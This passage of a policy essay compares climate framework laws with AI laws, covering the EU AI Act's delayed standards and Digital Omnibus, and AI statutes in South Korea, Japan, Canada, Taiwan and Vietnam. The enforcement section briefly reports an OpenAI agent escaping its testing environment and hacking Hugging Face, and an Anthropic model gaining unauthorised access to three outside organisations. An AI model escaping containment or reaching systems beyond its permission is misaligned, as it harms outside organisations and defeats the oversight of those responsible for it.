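In all three weakenings, the statute delayed the change after ministers had decided to retreat. The German amendment took ten months to pass the Bundestag, the Scottish one took about seven, and New Zealand's took less than three. Denmark's government could drop its 40% target in 2015 without any legislation, and councils run by Reform UK have been similarly free to abandon their climate commitments. According to the LSE, some had scrapped targets, three had withdrawn declarations of a climate emergency, and three had removed or restructured their climate committees. A delay of a few months is real but small for laws that are supposed to hold for decades.

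Any larger effect would come from ministers deciding against reversals because they did not want the fight. Such decisions leave little trace, but some of the LSE's interviewees believed they had happened, and researchers could check this in cabinet papers once archives open them.

Researchers could run a statistical test sooner. They would list the numerical climate targets in statutes and government strategies, and find the year in which each government's own projections first showed that it would miss its target. They would then measure how long each target lasted after that and how far the government lowered it. If statutory targets lasted longer or fell by less, legal form would have slowed the retreat. If there was no difference, needing a vote in parliament to change a target would have done little to protect it.

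Governments may put into law only the targets they already mean to keep, which would make statutes look stronger than they are. Comparing targets within one country under one government removes some of this bias. In the UK, the carbon budgets are statutory and the Paris pledge for 2030 is not, so the actions of a government hostile to both would show which it found easier to drop. The Conservatives' promise suggests it would be the pledge, because they would need an Act of Parliament to end the budgets but could miss the pledge while staying in the Paris Agreement.

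## The EU AI Act and the rules it left for later

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies directly, whereas most climate framework laws bind governments first and reach companies only through later rules. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and places duties on the makers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, which can do many tasks. It applies in all 27 member states without needing national legislation, and companies that break it face fines. In these respects it resembles an instrument law.

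The Act is also a framework statute, because it leaves others to settle what many of its duties mean in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write the technical requirements as harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Codes of practice, which companies can choose to sign, spell out the duties on general-purpose models. National authorities check compliance and approve the organisations that test products. The Commission can also change parts of the Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months.

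The duties on high-risk systems depend heavily on these later decisions, but the bans hardly do. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, while most of the rest of the Act went ahead. Comparing the two kinds of duty within one statute makes it easier to see how late rules affect a law.

### One duty, from the article to the check

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article gives no figure, and one figure could hardly suit both hiring software and software that reads X-rays. The company still needs to know how to measure accuracy, on which applicants, and how many mistakes are too many.

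Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail that the AI Act leaves out. CEN and CENELEC draft them, and the Commission then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that follows a standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to show why. Following the standards is voluntary.

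The company must then carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the software. For recruitment tools, the company itself compares the system with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it complies, and registers it in an EU database. If a standard exists, the company can work through a set of agreed tests. Otherwise it has to devise its own test, explain why the result is "appropriate", and sign the legal declaration based on its own judgment. An authority in France may later disagree with that judgment, and one in Poland may disagree with the French authority, so even a company that complies with the law can't be confident that it has.

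Without standards, makers of physical products can also lose the option to assess their own products. Some EU product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Digital Omnibus, allows it for a product containing high-risk AI only if standards or "common specifications" cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements for such systems. Common specifications are a fallback that the Commission can write itself. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to pay a notified body, an independent tester approved by a national authority. Many national authorities were also late, so a firm could need a notified body before any had been approved. The Omnibus eases this by letting testers already approved under product law assess AI for a time, provided they apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

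One standard now exists. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing and data handling. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard at the end of July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Firms already had an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023, but adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office found in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act, so following it gave no presumption of conformity.

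The new standard helps the recruitment company organise its work. It doesn't settle how accurate the software has to be.

### Promised and actual dates

All four kinds of later decision arrived after their deadlines. The table gives the original dates in the Act or in the Commission's requests.

| What firms were waiting for | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One in effect from October 2026, the rest still in development that month |
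| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Eight of 27 countries had notified a contact point by March 2026 |

The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how the standards fell behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act was published, so the committees began work on a text that politicians were still changing. After the committees missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission updated its request in June and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too. The first standard took effect about a year and a half after the original deadline.

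Firms need the guidelines before the standards, because they must first know whether the high-risk rules cover them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, reports that a draft of the guidelines appeared around the time the EU finalised the Omnibus. On the original timetable, firms would have had a draft only weeks before the duties began. The Omnibus postponed firms' high-risk duties but expressly left in force the Commission's duty to issue the guidelines.

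The figure for national authorities comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper. It is the number of contact points that governments had reported to the Commission seven months after the deadline. Some countries may have chosen their authorities without reporting a contact point, so the number that had chosen them was probably a little higher.

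The code for general-purpose models did best. It was ten weeks late, but it came out 23 days before the duties it explains.

Companies can be fined for failing to meet their duties under the Act, but it sets no penalty for a standards body or Commission department that misses a deadline. Member states can be taken to the EU's court for failing to carry out EU law, but that takes years. The Act also set no automatic consequence for late standards. It allowed the Commission to write common specifications instead, but these were not ready in time either.

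The standards also raise a question about who writes the law, because elected politicians chose the words "appropriate level of accuracy" but committees in private organisations will largely decide what those words require. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how those organisations develop the AI standards.

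### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson told reporters that there would be no pause in applying the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have delayed the high-risk duties. They would have begun a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on fixed final dates if that never happened. The Commission would therefore have had some control over when those duties took effect, and its own slowness could have delayed them further.

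Members of the European Parliament replaced this with fixed dates, which they said would give firms predictability (the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). This was an improvement because the duties now begin on a known day whether or not the standards are ready, unless the EU passes another amendment.

Negotiators agreed the text on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Until then, a careful firm had to prepare to meet those duties in August, even though it probably wouldn't need to.

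| Duty | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on nudification and child-abuse imagery | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
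| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses, which also include education, policing and border control, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The rules for the listed uses now apply three years and four months after the Act's entry into force instead of two years, and the rules for products apply after four years instead of three.

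The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules mostly exempt systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. Such a system has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the start date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, if its design doesn't change significantly. The 16-month postponement extended this exemption to products launched during those months. Software makers change their products often, so many products will lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

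### The Commission's reasons and its critics

In the recitals, which give the reasons for an EU law, the European Union blames the delay on late standards, common specifications and guidance, and on the slow creation of national authorities. It argues that keeping the original date would have raised firms' costs more than was justified. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives another motive, describing the Omnibus as part of an agenda to make Europe more competitive. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered it through Parliament, said it established legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture" (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

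Banks, which use AI for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring, welcomed the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that they only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

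Raposo is right that the core requirements for listed uses such as recruitment survived, but the Omnibus changed more than dates. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides when AI in a product counts as high-risk. It also softened a duty that had already applied since February 2025. Firms had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they only have to take measures to support it. The EU weakened this duty because firms had complained about the burden, not because a standard was missing.

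The breadth of the postponement also complicates the claim that late standards caused it, since a response to missing standards alone could have been narrower. Public bodies and some other organisations must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. This assessment depends more on a questionnaire from the AI Office than on any technical standard, yet the Omnibus postponed it along with everything else in the same part of the Act.

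The late standards probably still mattered a good deal. They gave the Commission a strong argument for delay, since even supporters of the Act could see that firms lacked the means to check their own compliance. They also turned a general complaint about regulation into a specific problem with a deadline. The EU might have postponed the duties anyway, because it was trying to simplify many laws, and finishing the standards on time in 2025 would not have removed that pressure.

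The Act never made its duties conditional on the late rules, so the delay did not automatically suspend those duties. To suspend them, politicians had to pass a new law, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal.

### The duties that did not wait

The original bans cover practices such as manipulating people in harmful ways or scoring them unfairly so that they lose rights. They took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. Organisations did not need a technical standard to stop running a social scoring system. But enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so for a year and a half there was little to make anyone comply with the bans.

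The ban on nudification apps shows how quickly the EU can act when it writes the rule into the statute. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to outrage earlier that year over images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The ban, which also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, applied from 2 December, less than seven months after negotiators agreed on it.

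Under the ban, companies may not sell a system intended to make such images. They also may not sell a system if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards suggested in the recitals include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. People or firms using a system break the ban only if they use it in order to make such images.

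"Reasonable and adequate" is about as vague as "appropriate", but lawmakers gave companies about four months from the Omnibus's entry into force to work out what it required. The vagueness matters less here because most of the targets are easy to identify. An app advertised for undressing people is illegal however anyone reads "adequate". Only the makers of general image generators have to worry about what the word requires. Recruitment software has no such obvious targets, so nearly every firm faces the same uncertainty as the makers of image generators.

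The transparency rules also largely took effect on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes have needed a label. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, says the Commission had published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice was available. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by the time enforcement began. Companies whose AI generators were already on the market got until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

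Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train their models. Makers of the most advanced models must also manage risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

These duties also rely on a code to explain them. The Commission has never requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and presents the code as a comparable tool. But signing it gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament Research Service points out. The code needs interpreting too, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to one of its commitments, on who in a company is responsible for managing severe risks. It applies the usual methods of legal interpretation,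 compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist.

The duties that took effect on schedule either needed no further rules or had a code or guidelines by the time they began. The postponed duties needed further rules that were not ready. This is the best evidence in the Act that late rules can delay a law's duties, but the two groups of duties also affect different organizations. A few dozen companies, many of them American or Chinese, make general-purpose models. High-risk duties fall on banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, which have more influence over their own governments, so the EU may have been firmer where the duties fell mostly on foreign companies.

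### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict a model's sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks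 or had not published summaries of their training data.

The requests followed a summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, an MEP who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that officials had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

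Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Part of the difficulty may be an exemption in Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under it, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company does not fit clearly into either category. No harmonised standard would settle this, so having the detailed rules on time would not have made the law's reach clear.

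In September a Commission spokesperson described the Act as "fully enforced" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, because the high-risk duties were still nearly 15 months away. The enforcement reported so far consists of questions, with no fine or recall, but the AI Office asked them within about three weeks of gaining its powers.

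Enforcement of the bans will be patchier. The AI Office handles systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms, so it is responsible for Grok. National authorities are responsible for a small nudification app that runs on somebody else's model. In a country that has not set up an authority, the ban applies but nobody can enforce it. The European Commission says that effective enforcement depends on member states choosing authorities and giving them enough resources.

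### The next deadlines

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, which can now inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. But it also left more rules for later:

- By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act's requirements with those of product laws.
- By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts saying where product laws already give enough protection for parts of the AI Act not to apply.
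- By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on how firms should monitor their systems after sale. This replaces a binding template that was due in February 2026.
- By 2 August 2028 new requirements for AI in machinery must apply.

The guidance on monitoring is due only three months before the duties on listed high-risk uses begin. If it is as late as the classification guidelines were, firms will again face duties without the promised help, and they can cite the EU's own recitals when they ask for more time.

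Machinery is more exposed to delays by the Commission. The Omnibus removed it from the main high-risk rules and required the Commission to write equivalent ones under a separate machinery law. The recruitment company has to comply on 2 December 2027 even if the Commission's guidance is late. But if the machinery rules are late, most of the Act's high-risk requirements will have no equivalent for AI in machines, because the statute contains no default rules.

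## Framework AI laws in South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea, Japan and Canada each drafted an AI statute that leaves more to be decided later than the EU's does. The South Korean and Japanese laws are in force. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) never got past committee.

| | South Korea | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 22 January 2026 | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
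| Who has duties | Firms that develop AI or build it into products | Mainly the government | Firms with "high-impact" systems, a term left to regulations |
| To do what | Tell users, label output, manage risks | Write a plan and guidelines, and advise firms | Assess and reduce risks, publish descriptions |
| By when | From the first day, but the ministry is holding back most fines until at least January 2027 | The Act sets no dates | On a date the cabinet would choose |
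| Consequence | Corrective orders, fines of up to 30 million won | None | Fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and more for the worst offences |

South Korea listed the uses it wanted to regulate and attached small fines, while Canada proposed large fines and left out the list.

### What South Korea's Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls it the first statute to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation. The industrial part is the longest, with 17 articles on technology and industry compared with six on the duties of companies (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

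Those duties fall on firms that develop AI and firms that put somebody else's AI into a product. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in iNews24, a Korean news site, that an online shop is covered if it builds a customer chatbot on another company's language model, but a firm is not covered just because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

Firms must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must mark generative AI output. Deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is obvious.

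The statute itself defines high-impact AI. According to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system must be able to significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and be used in one of ten listed areas. These include energy, health care, police use of biometric data, hiring and lending, and school assessment. The government can add others by decree.

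A company selling software that ranks job applicants would therefore have to decide, before selling it, whether the effect on applicants is "significant". It can ask the science ministry for a ruling. If the effect is significant, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the company needs a risk management plan, a way of explaining the software's results, protection for users and a human supervisor. It must post the main points and the supervisor's contact details on its website or premises, and keep records for five years. An assessment of the effect on people's rights is optional, though public bodies are supposed to favour products that have one.

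If a company skips all this, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem and can fine it only if it disobeys. The other two grounds for a fine are failing to tell users about the AI and failing to appoint a representative in South Korea when the law requires one.

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a foreign firm with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds at which it must appoint a local representative, that is 0.003% of revenue. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of revenue, a thousand times that share. A South Korean corrective order could cost a company far more than the fine, since it might have to change its product.

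### What the decree settled

Eichen writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the statute "offers scant detail on the scope of obligations". The Act left much of that detail to an enforcement decree, which the government makes without a vote in the Assembly. The ministry missed its June 2025 target for a draft (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). It published one on 8 September, after more than 70 rounds of consultation (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*).

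Formal public comment closed on 22 December. Two days later the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). That left firms 29 days before the decree took effect. But it took effect on the same day as the Act, whereas most of the EU's standards are still late.

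The decree set some numbers that the Act had left open. Makers of very large models must report to the ministry on how they identify and reduce risks, and the decree limits this duty to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty applies only if the model also uses state-of-the-art technology and is likely to affect basic rights widely, which gives the ministry some room to decide who is covered.

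In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the draft, Min points out that the computing threshold is ten times the EU's and predicts that very few models will ever reach it. That looks doubtful, because the computing power used to train the largest models has grown several-fold a year, so a fixed threshold will cover more models over time unless the ministry raises it.

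Min's complaint about the list of high-impact uses is harder to answer, because the ministry could have added new areas by decree, without going back to the Assembly, but chose not to. He concludes that the government prioritised industry so heavily that the Act's regulatory functions are "largely symbolic", and that real oversight of AI will have to come from South Korea's privacy law, which has a stronger enforcement agency.

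### The first year

The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which officials generally hold off on investigations and fines except in serious cases, such as a death or a violation of human rights. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration's advice to exporters, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation".

Most contact between the ministry and firms has therefore come through a help desk, which had received 461 online questions by late September (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Of these, 212 were about notices and labels, and 117 were about how to tell whether a system was high-impact.

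The ministry's guidelines let firms mark AI output with an invisible, machine-readable watermark, but a firm that does so must also tell users at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the output. Some firms see little point in a hidden mark if they must also notify users. A legal expert told the newspaper that the duty falls on the wrong company, because the maker of a model can embed a watermark more easily than a business that only uses the model.

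The other recurring problem is the word "significant". Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks people can reasonably disagree about which effects are significant. He wants the test set out in the Act or a binding decree, where firms could rely on it, rather than in a ministry notice. A lawyer argued in mid-November that it remained unclear who owes which duties, and that victims have too little recourse when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

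The grace period ends in January 2027. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it, according to the newspaper Electronic Times. The federation argued that the ministry had still not finalised its notice on the responsibilities of high-impact AI firms. A developer it quoted feared having to rebuild a system built to the provisional criteria.

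The same article cites a survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing. But the survey came out in January, the month the law took effect, so it is weak evidence of how ready firms are now.

### Which amendments pass

The Assembly has already amended the Act several times. The first amendment passed on 31 December 2025, before the Act took effect. It renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, expanded its mandate, defined "training data" and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Under changes that took effect in July 2026, public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy, and people who struggle to use AI can get support, the newspaper Edaily reports. In October an amendment required projects that build training data with government money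 to share the data through a public platform (Newspim).

These changes mostly promote AI, while proposals to regulate it more strictly have moved more slowly. Members introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that could threaten national security. Another would make firms set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would classify software that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. Other bills would loosen the rules, for example by exempting colour correction from labelling. In early August, seven bills were with the responsible committee and two were still open for public comment.

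On 6 November, the government's strategy committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify the current criteria for firms instead of adding duties (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It made an exception for cases where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. The decision came after members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years.

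### Japan: a plan, a headquarters and a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has 28 articles and no penalties. It mainly places duties on the government. Under the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the government must adopt a basic plan for AI, issue guidelines in line with international norms, and study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. The government must then give firms guidance and advice based on its findings. A headquarters chaired by the prime minister, with every other cabinet minister as a member, drafts the plan.

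Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, firms that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. The Act does not define cooperation and sets no penalty for ignoring official advice, but its article on guidance lets the government "take other necessary measures", which might include publicly naming a company.

The Act sets no date for the plan or for review. Still, the cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025, less than four months after the headquarters was set up. Its three principles are to promote innovation while reducing risks, to respond quickly to change, and to pursue domestic and international policy together. Its four policies are to get people and public offices to use AI, strengthen Japan's ability to build it, make it more trustworthy, and prepare society to work alongside it. Little in the plan resembles a binding rule for companies.

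Japan's government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, but it later changed its approach. An official outline of the AI Promotion Act says Japan is "lagging behind in AI development and use" and that many citizens are worried about AI. The government chose to promote AI and rely on existing law, such as the rules on copyright and personal data, to deal with harm.

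The argument for leaving penalties out of Japan's AI Promotion Act is that guidance works there. Ministries have long steered companies with advice that has no legal force, and companies usually follow it because they will need the ministry's goodwill again. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the Act as "innovation-first" and as a significant transition from Japan's soft-law (non-binding) approach. For companies the change is small, because the Act still relies on guidance.

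The argument is weaker for foreign companies, which make the most capable models and depend less on Japanese ministries. The Act does not specify whether it covers them, although discussions in parliament indicated that it should (Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*). In October 2025, when OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 was producing clips with characters that resembled well-known anime characters, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said the government had asked the company not to infringe Japanese copyright. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control after complaints from several countries, so it is unclear whether the request had any effect.

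Japan's law is hard to call symbolic in Jens Newig's sense, because it does not mislead people about its purpose. Its title describes it as a law to promote AI, and no reader would expect it to restrain a company.

### Canada: heavy fines and a missing definition

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. AIDA would have required firms to work out whether a system was high-impact. If it was, they would have had to reduce the risk of harm and bias, check that their measures worked, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if it was likely to cause serious harm.

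The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria set in regulations. Those regulations did not exist, so a company could not tell from the bill whether it had any duties. In March 2023 the government said that writing the regulations would take about two years after the bill passed.

Critics objected that MPs were voting on fines of up to 3% of global revenue without knowing who might have to pay them, the usual complaint about skeleton legislation. They also objected that the regulator would be an official in the industry department, which was responsible for promoting AI.

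In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent MPs a list of seven kinds of system that he proposed to add to the bill, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and online content moderation. The government took about 17 months to produce the list, and the technology had not become easier to predict in that time. The gap in the original bill therefore looks more like an undecided policy than a necessary response to rapid change. South Korea's Act, which a legal analysis from the Taiwanese university NYCU compares with AIDA, listed its ten areas in the statute when it passed.

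The amendments came too late to save the bill, which was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 and so died. Canadian developers had only general laws and a voluntary code on generative AI from September 2023. In May 2025 a new government appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. In June he said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the old bill would need re-examining.

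### Newer laws in Taiwan and Vietnam

Two other Asian legislatures passed general AI laws in December 2025. Like Japan's law, Taiwan's AI Basic Act sets principles for the government and imposes no fines on companies. It also requires the digital ministry to develop a way of classifying AI by risk, and gives the government two years to bring other laws into line with it. Vietnam's law is closer to South Korea's, because it puts duties on firms according to risk and leaves many of the details to decrees. It took effect in March 2026, with extra time for systems already in use to comply.

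Governments in East and Southeast Asia that wanted a general AI law have mostly chosen a short statute, with rules to follow, over the European approach of writing long lists of requirements into the law itself.

### Does a thin law grow?

Defenders of starting with a less detailed statute argue that a government learns which definitions cause trouble only after firms try to apply them. South Korea's experience partly supports this. Questions to the help desk were mainly about labelling, and by September a committee of the Assembly was considering a bill to divide the labelling duty between the maker of a model and the firm that uses it. The EU put far more detail into its statute and still had to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems.

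Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also considers South Korea's first year, which puts guidance ahead of punishment, a useful reference for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services and would benefit from light rules elsewhere.

Unlike Min, ITIF worries that the Korean Act is already too heavy and that its "blunt regulatory mandates" could damage its industrial aims. Since the fines are small and the ministry isn't yet imposing them, this worry must rest mainly on the burden of paperwork and uncertainty, which is real for a start-up without a lawyer.

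Critics reply that laws that start with few duties stay that way, because people in power have little reason to add more. So far, the evidence from South Korea favours the critics. The ministry did not use its power to extend the high-impact list, the amendments that passed mostly helped industry, and the strategy committee has now told ministries to avoid new duties. But the Act is less than a year old, and an accident or scandal could change the politics quickly, as the outcry over Grok's images did in the EU.

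Unfinished rules can also become a reason to delay enforcement. The employers' federation says the ministry should not fine anyone until its notice is finished, but the ministry decides when to finish it. The ministry can also extend the grace period on its own, whereas the EU had to pass an amending law. If the ministry finishes the notice and begins investigating in early 2027, the defenders will have a good example of a law that started gently and was later enforced. If it extends the grace period without setting an end date, Min's description of the Act as largely symbolic will be hard to dispute.

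## Does the climate record carry over to AI?

In its first year, South Korea's AI law resembles several climate framework laws in their early years, because it is in force but its harder parts still depend on a ministry. Researchers in Britain and Australia see further similarities and think people drafting AI laws should learn from climate laws. How much they can learn depends on how similar the two problems are, since methods that work for limiting tonnes of carbon dioxide may not work for preventing bias in hiring software.

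### Why researchers compare the two

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, commissioned case studies of three areas that policymakers often compare with AI: medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. For the emissions study, Diski and Collington reviewed the literature, interviewed eight people in March 2023 and held a roundtable with eight participants.

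Emissions come from activity across the economy, so no single sector regulator can deal with them, and Diski and Collington see AI spreading in the same way. In both fields, governments also face a few powerful companies. They think Britain can have some influence in both, although outcomes depend on the whole world and Britain produces about 1% of global emissions.

The interviewees liked a law that fixes the goal and lets each elected government choose the means. They blamed disappointing results mostly on poor policy and on the power of firms, which know more than officials do, rather than on the Act. One person who had helped develop the Act said nobody could have built it without the existing environmental regulator and emissions data. Another thought its greatest weakness was that it had no approach covering both the extraction and the use of fossil fuels.

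British AI policy has a similar gap. Existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A health regulator can therefore act on a diagnostic tool, but no regulator has a general power over the company that trained the model inside it.

Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, drew lessons for AI from all three case studies. Their main lesson is that AI needs independent institutions with enough money and legal backing to last. They argue that a government can set these up before it fully understands the technology, because older British regulators also developed in response to evidence of harm. They accept that there is "no perfect analogy for AI".

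The climate study's interviews were about emissions, so extending its findings to AI is the researchers' own argument. The interviewees also generally thought the Act was resilient, but two and a half years later the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

Milica Stilinovic, Francesco Bailo and Jonathon Hutchinson of the University of Sydney argue in Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* that AI laws concentrate on intended uses, while much of the harm comes from people experimenting. Deepfake pornography began spreading from Reddit in 2017, but governments didn't start trying to regulate it until 2019. They argue that climate governance has at least kept attention on an uncertain risk for decades, but concede that it has yet to show it can meaningfully cut emissions. That seems too harsh on climate policy as a whole, but a system that holds attention without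 getting results is close to what sceptics mean by symbolic.

### Carbon has a unit and AI harm does not

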